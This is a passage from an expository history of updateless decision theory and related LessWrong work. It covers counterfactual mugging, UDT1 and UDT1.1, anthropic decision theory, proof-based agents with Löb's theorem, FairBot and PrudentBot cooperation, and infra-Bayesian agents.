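Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, devised a case that separates updating from the other issues in dispute. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent meets Omega, the community's usual name for a being that predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega says it tossed a fair coin and is asking the agent for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent had never heard of this game and will never meet Omega again.

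Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

dollars, while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs $100.

An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn about the game and the result of the toss at the same moment. He also specified that the coin is deterministic. Otherwise the agent might pay for the sake of another version of itself that collects the $10,000 in a parallel branch of a quantum universe.

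Being someone who pays gets Parfit's hitchhiker out of the desert, but it gains the agent facing Omega nothing in the world that agent is in. CDT, EDT and TDT all recommend refusing. A TDT agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its computation, but it weighs the results after it has become certain that the coin landed tails. Yudkowsky said that he did not know how to handle the problem and that it lay outside the class his theory covered.

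Nesov's readers argued about whether to pay. One imagined the coin landing heads and Omega saying that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent had not refused to pay. The agent would then wish it were someone who pays. So while heads and tails are still equally probable, it should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when asked. Another reader replied that the results are no longer equally probable, because the coin has landed. Both understood the rules, but they disagreed about whether the agent should keep giving weight to a possibility it knows is false.

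A third reader proposed a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, for $100 each. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the case includes things Nesov had carefully left out, such as your friendship with Bob and the favours he may do you in future.

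The most troublesome objection concerned a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, with probability p that it is No-mega. Then a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. One reader replied that an agent facing Omega knows it has not met No-mega. An ordinary agent can reason that way, but an updateless one can't, because it chooses its policy using the original p. Another reader argued that a third being, who rewards people for paying, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the agent's prior, and someone with a different prior could reasonably refuse.

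In a later, symmetrical variant, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to end up $9,900 ahead, while one that always refuses gets nothing. This makes paying look better, but it also changes the problem, because the agent can now treat its answer as evidence of what it would have answered on the other side, and so of money it is about to receive. The game is therefore much like Newcomb's problem, and a one-boxer could pay in it but still refuse in Nesov's original.

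### From a verdict to an algorithm

Nesov's case shows what not updating means in one situation. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted that August, gave a general procedure. Dai called the decision algorithm's source code S, its input X (a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data) and its output Y. He asked what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other output Z.

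He began with how S's output affects other programs. If S returns Y on input X, any program that runs S on X as a subroutine will receive Y. Other programs may contain a subroutine that differs from S but is logically tied to it, such as one that is written differently but always gives the same output, or one that always gives the first bit of S's output. Choosing Y also determines what those subroutines return. A predictor's model of the agent can be a subroutine of this kind.

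To account for physical consequences, we treat the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so its designers give it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Running a candidate produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in it. The agent's utility function U assigns a value to each combination of histories, with one history per program.

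The agent usually can't work out exactly what each program would do if S returned Y. Dai therefore assumed that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities for these logical questions. The agent considers each possible output and returns the one with the highest expected utility. In the notation of McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, the agent maximizes

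EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where E is a combination of execution histories, the sum runs over all such combinations, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent returns Y on input X.

The agent's uncertainty therefore appears in two places. M covers logical uncertainty, about what a given program does. Uncertainty about which program is the real world goes into U. In the simplest case, where the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum:

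U(E) = w₁ × u₁(E₁) + w₂ × u₂(E₂) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on do the work of prior probabilities, and nothing the agent observes ever alters them.

For counterfactual mugging, Dai wrote a short program that gives the agent a starting balance of $100. If the coin goes against the agent, the program calls S and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin goes the agent's way, the program calls Omega's predictor, which examines S to find out what it would return in the losing branch, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100". Each branch has a weight of one half.

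| What S returns when Omega asks | Balance in the losing branch | Balance in the winning branch | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "give $100" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| refusal | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, as in Nesov's calculation. The predictor doesn't need to be perfect. Paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

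### Bayesian answers without Bayesian updating

A theory that ignored evidence in general would be useless, so Dai also showed that his algorithm can behave like an ordinary Bayesian. In his example, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

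Suppose that r red balls and w white balls remain. The agent's answer to this history affects its score only in runs of the program that contain this history. Among those runs, the next ball is red in a proportion r/(r + w). The answer p that maximizes

r × log p + w × log(1 − p)

is p = r/(r + w), which is just what a Bayesian who had been updating all along would say. In Dai's sample run the agent answers 5/10, then 4/9 after a red ball, 3/8 after another red, and 3/7 after a white. There are 252 equally likely orders of the colours, and an agent that answers in this way scores log₂(1/252), or about −7.98, in every one of them. An agent that always answered 0.5 would score −10.

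The agent still assigns probability to the other histories, but its answer makes no difference to them, so they add the same amount to every option's score and don't affect the choice. In counterfactual mugging, the branch where Omega would have paid does affect the choice, because what Omega does there depends on the agent's answer here. Updating is therefore a shortcut that is safe when the discarded possibilities don't depend on what the agent is about to do, but CDT and EDT agents update in every case.

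### Borrowed parts and missing parts

Dai introduced his post as an attempt to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own. In the comments he credited Nesov with solving counterfactual mugging by not updating. Nesov had been arguing for this approach for months and didn't think it especially new. He described it as ordinary expected utility applied to a whole strategy instead of one decision.

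Others had come close to it too. Gary Drescher pointed out in the discussion that *Good and Real* contains a more complicated case, in which he argued that an agent should give up $1,000 even though it can deduce that the large box is empty. He had also defended using the coin's original probabilities. Steve Rayhawk wrote that he and Anna Salamon had noticed a similar rule about four months before Nesov posted it. They had not written it up properly, partly because it did not explain how to handle programs that refer to each other's output, so they did not see it as the central insight. According to a comment under *Counterfactual Mugging*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 on the ideas of someone named Korff, who had come up with essentially the same problem.

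Yudkowsky had also already had the idea that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of a computation. He congratulated Dai on reaching it and called it the key insight behind his own version of timeless decision theory. He had withheld it, partly for a possible doctoral thesis and partly to test would-be AI researchers. Dai had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely, and the congratulations surprised him.

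Dai's contribution was to combine these ideas in one algorithm. Yudkowsky's theory treated the choice as a logical fact but still updated on observations. Nesov's approach did not update, but he had explained it in scattered comments, and Dai told him that a reader "almost has to have the same idea already" to understand him. Because Dai wrote worlds as programs and preferences as a function of their execution histories, his algorithm had no updating step, and he did not need to forbid updating. Anyone could also work through a small example and check the answer.

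Dai left some large gaps, most of which he pointed out himself. Nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition. Dai called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder, and he described translating human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs as a second major open problem. He included the search through every possible output only for simplicity. Yudkowsky added that someone had to define formally when an agent's decision is tied to that of a copy in a world that the agent's evidence has ruled out.

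These placeholders let Dai make progress before he had a theory of logical uncertainty, because anyone can see what a sensible mathematical intuition would conclude in the small examples. They also hid a mistake that took him about six months to find.

### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai described the mistake in February 2010 with a new problem. Omega tells the agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

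Most people would have copy 1 choose A and copy 2 choose B. Given the input "1", however, the original algorithm, now known as UDT1, has to work out what returning A implies about its output on input "2". One possibility is that it implies the other copy also returns A. By symmetry, returning B would then imply that the other copy returns B, so the agent expects nothing either way. The other possibility is that returning A implies that the other copy returns B, and vice versa. Then A and B both seem to be worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return A. But the other copy goes through the same reasoning on input "2" and might as well return A too, so both copies end up with nothing.

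The problem with UDT1, as Dai specified it, is that it picks an output for one input at a time. He had often described it instead as finding the best complete strategy and then acting on it. He had assumed that optimizing each output separately would produce that strategy, because the algorithm took account of the logical connections between its instances.

He corrected this in UDT1.1. The agent sets its input aside and evaluates every policy, meaning every rule that assigns an output to each possible input. It picks the best policy and then looks up what that policy assigns to the input it received. This problem has four policies.

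| Output on input "1" | Output on input "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for first. The agent breaks the tie before it looks at its number, and since both copies run the same code, they break it the same way. If they choose the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

McAllister writes the new quantity as

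EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy. The input X no longer appears in the formula. In principle the agent could do the whole calculation once, remember the best policy, and never calculate an expected utility again. The price is a much larger search. With two possible outputs and 20 possible inputs, UDT1 compares two options at each decision, but UDT1.1 has to compare 1,048,576 policies.

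The idea of choosing a whole policy predates 2010. Nesov had discussed whole strategies in the comments on Dai's original post. In the urn example, Dai had suggested approximating the right predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score, which is a search over policies. In the comments, he had also considered an AI that works out what its creator would have written in a giant table with an entry for every possible input. Rayhawk pointed out that a creator who reasons by CDT would sometimes write a refusal in the entry for Omega. Dai had thought that two descriptions of his theory were equivalent, and the problem of the numbered copies showed that they weren't.

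Some readers thought the problem was too easy to be worth posting. Dai replied that they were explaining how they would choose themselves, when the task was to design an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one it might face. A person who assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2 chooses a policy without noticing, but an algorithm won't do this unless someone has written that step in.

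Here two agents with the same code and preferences had failed to coordinate by considering the logical connections between their choices. Dai also concluded that agents with different code and preferences might never reach a good and fair result by that means alone.

### Turning anthropic puzzles into questions of preference

UDT has no step at which the agent asks which copy it is. A program for Sleeping Beauty calls her algorithm, S, once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with the same input each time. S chooses its output by considering everywhere that output has an effect. When Yudkowsky first considered what this meant, he called it a huge bullet to bite, even by his standards. In his example, tails leads to one copy of the agent in a red room. Heads leads to one copy in a red room and a googolplex (more than there are atoms in the observable universe) in green rooms.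 A UDT agent that wakes up in a red room bets as if the chance of tails were 50%, because its output on seeing red affects just one red room either way. It does not treat tails as almost certain, even though nearly every copy would see green under heads.

Armstrong (2017) worked this approach out in detail in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, and describes his theory as the anthropic version of UDT. In his example, a machine offers Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the highest price x she would pay for it. She can't tell her awakenings apart, so she makes the same decision each time.

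Suppose Beauty adds up the gains of all her copies. On heads there is one purchase, which loses x. On tails there are two, and each gains 1 − x. Her expected total is

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

so she buys at any price below £2/3. Now suppose she cares about the *average* gain of her copies. Her expected average is

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x

and she buys only below £1/2. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer. Neither of them used any probability except the coin's, which is one half.

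Selfish agents are harder to classify because selfishness has more than one meaning. Armstrong explains this with a variant in which no Beauty exists beforehand and the coin decides whether one agent or two are created. If only one is created, it may be the one labelled Sleeping Beauty or the one labelled Snow White. A *physically* selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the agent with her own label, so she is indifferent to a world in which only Snow White exists. A *psychologically* selfish one also counts Snow White as herself when only Snow White exists, because the two are psychologically identical.

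| What the agent cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| A cause to which every copy gives its winnings | £2/3 |
| The total welfare of everyone, or of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average welfare of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically defined | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically defined | £1/2 |

An agent who averages over a larger population falls in between. If she counts the welfare of n other people, the most she will pay is £(2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). This is £1/2 when n is zero, about 65 pence when n is ten, and close to £2/3 when n is very large. The probabilities halfers assign depend on which class of observers they count themselves among, and the choice of class seems arbitrary. In Armstrong's treatment, this well-known difficulty becomes the question of whose welfare to average.

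Armstrong argues that the usual ways of grounding probability don't settle whether heads has probability 1/2 or 1/3. Over many repetitions, about half of the experiments involve heads but only a third of the awakenings do, and the idea of long-run frequency doesn't determine which to count. His results for unselfish agents need only modest assumptions, chiefly that an agent can commit its later selves to a decision if they remember the commitment and share its preferences. His results for selfish agents need a stronger principle about copies whose choices are linked, and he accepts that a causal decision theorist could reject it. When the agents are not identical, his theory also needs an agreed way of dividing the gains from cooperation, which he does not supply.

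Dai had already treated the presumptuous philosopher in this way in 2009. Suppose the experiment costs a dollar, and skipping it and relying on the more populous theory causes a fatal accident if the less populous theory is true. UDT gives the two theories equal weight, but the decision is repeated about a trillion times more often in worlds where the more populous theory is true. So for every person killed by skipping the experiment, about a trillion people each save a dollar. This turns the puzzle about evidence into a moral question about whether enough tiny benefits can outweigh a death.

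Dai saw several ways to respond. People can adjust their morality to fit their intuitions about evidence, or adjust their views about evidence to fit their moral intuitions, depending on which intuitions they trust more. They might also decide that morality and evidence should not be so closely connected, in which case the approach is a mistake. Dai admitted to wavering between the first two responses.

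Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to this work, held a similar view. He found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, when the theory mostly pushes the problem "under the rug". He argued that someone who goes through many experiments that split observers will see results with some particular frequency. That frequency seems to be a question of fact, which the person's preferences shouldn't affect.

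Dai answered with a thought experiment. In each round, experimenters make two copies of a subject called A, and all three guess whether they are A. The experimenters then reveal the labels, give a cake to a new copy of each person who guessed correctly, and delete everybody except A. The survivor remembers being A in every round. Yet guessing "not A" is the better policy for someone who wants his copies to eat cake, because it is right for two of the three. Slepnev objected that deleting observers to change the frequency was cheating. Only a third of everyone who learned a label, he said, learned that they were A.

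Neither persuaded the other. Dai had shown that the frequency a survivor remembers can be a poor guide to action, but Slepnev had asked what someone in the experiment should expect to see, and Dai's example does not answer that. An agent using UDT can choose without an answer. Whether that solves the anthropic puzzles depends on whether they involve anything more than choosing well. Dai was still raising this question in 2023. If different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences, he asked, where do those preferences come from?

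### Values that refer to oneself

Armstrong's table includes selfish agents, but they do not fit easily into UDT. The utility function in Dai's algorithm takes the histories of whole worlds and returns a number. These histories describe each world from the outside, so they don't mark anyone in it as *me*. A UDT agent can therefore care about a person who meets a certain description, but not about a person simply because that person is itself. Preferences that depend on which person is oneself are called indexical values, and most people seem to have them.

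Dai gave a simple example of the trouble they cause. An egoist is about to step into a copying machine. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to be either copy with equal probability, so it prefers two units for the other copy, which is worth 1 unit to it on average instead of 0.5. But the choosing copy is still an egoist, so it takes the single unit for itself. Indexical values are therefore reflectively inconsistent, because the original would have wanted to rewrite itself beforehand so as not to make that choice.

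In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai looked for a design that would make an agent selfish. One design gives the agent a utility function that depends only on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent that maximizes the reward it perceives, works this way. Another design lets the agent's values change as it learns. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Both kinds of agent refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging, and would rewrite themselves if they could. A third design is reflectively consistent because it builds a detailed, permanent description of the agent into its utility function from the beginning. But humans are not born with such a description in their brains, so this cannot be how we came to be selfish.

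One commenter thought Dai was asking for too much, because a brain doesn't need a description of its owner. It can refer to whichever person it is in, just as a stored file position refers to whatever data is at that position on its own computer. This is a plausible account of how selfishness works, but it doesn't make selfishness consistent. If we copy the computer and then change the files on one of the machines, the same stored file position refers to different data on each. Armstrong makes the same point with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" but want different things.

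Dai thought that people would also react to the inconsistency differently from his artificial agents. An AI whose values had narrowed with experience would judge the matter by its current values, so it would freeze them as they were. A person might reflect on the same history and decide that the narrowing was a mistake and that they should return to earlier values. Someone who went back to before the first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Or they might keep both their selfishness and the inconsistency, to avoid an alien way of making decisions. Dai did not know which of these was right. He wrote that people use something mysterious called "normativity" or "philosophy" to judge themselves, and decision theory does not show what they would conclude by using it.

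In 2023 Dai put indexical values first in a list of seven problems in this line of work. He wrote that UDT "solves" the problem (his quotation marks) by assuming that the agent has no such values. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to care about them is irrational. She compared it to procrastination, in which a person's present and future selves want different things and would both benefit from an agreement. Her argument gives a person good reason to commit before stepping into the copying machine, but it is less clear what reason it gives a copy who never committed and can now get a unit of pleasure. Dai said he was still comfortable calling most of the seven problems wide open.

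## Third episode: proving that programs can cooperate

Dai's algorithm depended on a "mathematical intuition" that nobody knew how to build. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev replaced it with a search for formal proofs. Any competent programmer could write such a search, although no computer could run it long enough to be useful. The change made the theory precise enough for people to find faults that had gone unnoticed in verbal arguments. It also led to a theorem that two programs with different source code can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each because it has proved that the other will, which most people disbelieve at first.

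### An agent that searches for proofs

In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world is a program that returns a utility, and the agent is a subprogram that the world calls. The agent can read the source code of both. It goes through every formal proof up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form

if agent() = a, then world() = u

and then performs the act a that appears with the highest u. The world program for Newcomb's problem calls the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to work out the payment. Both calls return the same value, so the code of the world is enough to prove that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000. The agent takes one box.

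It is strange that this works, because the agent is deterministic and takes only one of the two acts, so the theorem about the other act has a false premise. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Slepnev explained why the agent still cannot prove, for example, that taking both boxes would bring a billion dollars. If it found such a proof, it would take both boxes, and the premise would be true while the conclusion was false. A sound proof system, which proves only truths, cannot contain such a proof. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a follow-up post, adds that the acts the agent will not take therefore look to it like consistent possible worlds, although they are not.

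A reader pointed out that the same fact about false premises causes trouble for Dai's original design, which used probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose act 1 would bring 1,000 and act 2 would bring 5, but a malicious mathematical intuition module outputs that act 1 leads to 1 and act 2 leads to 5. The agent chooses act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent did not perform act 1, so a module that outputs only true statements can still lead the agent to choose the worse act.

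### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's agent is safe if it searches long enough to find the straightforward proof about each act. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician in the same community, was the first to notice what can happen otherwise. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and acts on the first proof it finds that one choice is best. It might find a proof of this sentence, X:

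If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it doesn't, it gets no more than $5.

The second half of X is absurd, but an agent that acts on a proof of X takes the $5. The premise of the second half is then false, so X is true.

To see why X would have a proof at all, we need a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We write PA ⊢ φ when PA proves the sentence φ. Logicians can encode proofs as numbers, so PA can also express the claim that φ has a proof in PA, which we write □φ. One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every sentence φ. Löb showed that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

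If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA can also check the proof of ψ and confirm that ψ is provable, so it proves φ.
2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. We assumed that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA has proved ψ. It can therefore confirm □ψ, and φ follows from step 3.

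In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev applied the theorem to the two notes. One program searches for a proof of X and passes any proof it finds to the agent, which checks it and acts on it. If X is provable, the agent takes the $5, which makes X true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □X → X, and by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and takes the $5.

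A designer could build such a search by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays the $10. The straightforward proof that the $10 is better has to work through that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with the acts likely to have the shortest proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov had already found the main repair, which Slepnev described in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not perform some act, and if so, it performs that act. They called this playing chicken with the universe. Suppose PA proved that taking the $10 brings no more than $5. PA can also prove from the world's code that taking it brings $10, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The new rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would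 have proved something false. If PA is sound, the spurious proof doesn't exist.

The repaired agent always performs the act that PA proves to be best, if there is one. If it finds no theorem about some act, its instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair." To learn whether a proof of any length exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Later versions in provability logic did not need the oracle.

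Readers suggested simpler repairs. One was to ignore any conditional whose shortest proof works by refuting its premise. Slepnev replied that someone could tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, so a guarantee of good behaviour would depend on details that nobody knew how to describe. Another reader proposed a small chance of replacing the agent with a program that acts at random, so that every act is possible and ordinary conditional probabilities are defined. Slepnev doubted that this would work unless all copies of the agent were replaced together.

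### From identical code to proofs about behaviour

Economists and computer scientists had already studied games between programs that can read each other. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs then cooperate, and if one player submits anything else, the other's program defects. Tennenholtz showed that in games generally, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least the payoff that the others could limit that player to.

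Others had published the identical-text program before him, and the LessWrong community later named it CliqueBot. It is fragile, because two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment or is written in another programming language.

Slepnev wanted programs that could cooperate without being identical. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), he described two programs that may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the two will do the same thing. He thought he could prove that they cooperate, but he had studied the subject for only four days. He posted his proof for others to check and warned that it was probably wrong or incomplete. Several readers confused what is true with what a program can prove. One suggested that a program about to defect could infer that the other will defect too, conclude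 that both will do the same thing, and so cooperate. Slepnev pointed out that this program would cooperate with everyone.

The finished version came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

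When FairBot meets another FairBot, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at the same institute, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch reports that all of them got it wrong at first. Most expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

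In fact, both FairBots cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B, and PA ⊢ □B → A. If there is a proof that one FairBot cooperates, the other finds it and cooperates. PA can verify this from their code.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two parts of step 1.
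3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who can prove both sentences together can prove each separately.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B as φ.

The proof exists, so each program finds it and cooperates. The argument also works for programs with different source code. They can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems, if those systems have enough in common. Researchers call this *Löbian cooperation*.

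Mutual defection would be equally consistent, but two FairBots cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this program cooperates by default, two of them defect against each other, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate.

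### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would pay more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it passes the opponent on two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

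PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs it because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that this search will fail requires showing that PA doesn't prove such falsehoods, and PA cannot show this because it cannot prove its own consistency. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would not cooperate with a copy of itself.

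Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The table gives the payoff to the program on the left.

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

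PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot and any other program that cooperates with PrudentBot but fails the second test. Barasz and colleagues also proved that some test of this kind is necessary, because a program that cooperates with FairBot and considers only proofs about how its opponent treats it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against CooperateBot, though some readers may feel it deserves cooperation in return. Their example is someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

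PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column of the table, but no program is best against all opponents. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not turn this idea into a satisfactory definition of the best program.

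### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, search through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is very small, it finds no proof and defects. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and concluded that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate once k is large enough. He extended the result to pairs of different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

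*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) notes that Critch's theorem requires a further condition on the proof system, and lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues specified one proof system exactly and used the proof assistant Lean to check that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate for every sufficiently large k. AI agents wrote most of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that when FairBotₖ meets its mirror image, FairBotₖ defects and the other program cooperates.

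PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proof searches because it has to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same length limit as the search. With unlimited searches, PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system, but a program with a limited search can only be given a higher limit. The outcomes of several pairings that Duclaux and colleagues studied depend on this open problem.

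Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a different approach that avoids proofs. The program simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action, but with a small probability it cooperates without simulating anything. This keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Programs such as FairBot know their opponent's code and have nothing to learn from experience. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for learning agents whose world is too complicated for them to model fully, perhaps because it contains other agents that predict them. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one, and rates each policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues,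 May 2026) presented the first working implementation, for simple problems.

The way these agents update resembles UDT. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ with a weight λ, together with a number b. When the agent observes an event L, it makes the change

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where g is the payoff function and L equals 1 in histories that fit the observation and 0 in the rest. An ordinary Bayesian drops the histories that the observation rules out. This agent adds their expected payoff to b, so that its later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start. A normalization step follows.

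In the Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent chose a probability p of one-boxing, or taking only the opaque box. A predictor with accuracy α read this policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Always one-boxing therefore earns $10α on average, and always taking both boxes earns $(11 − 10α). One-boxing is better when α exceeds 0.55, which is Lewis's threshold for these amounts. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

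This checks that the program works, but it is only weak evidence for the theory behind it. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also built in the assumption that the prediction depends on the policy, which makes one-boxing the better choice. Given all this information, an agent that maximized the ordinary expected value of its policy would have done the same. The paper's claim that the agent outperforms CDT here rests on an argument about what CDT would recommend.

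Another of their experiments does test the worst-case rule. Two slot-machine arms pay $1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better arm occasionally costs $1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for either kind of world. Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would under the best possible policy.

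| How often worlds are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped greatly when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but it didn't help when the prior was right, and it hurt performance in worlds that were mostly safe. These results concern robustness to a bad prior and don't involve a predictor. The implementation handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so it is still far from a general learning agent that can cope with being predicted.

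### From theorems about programs to rational choice

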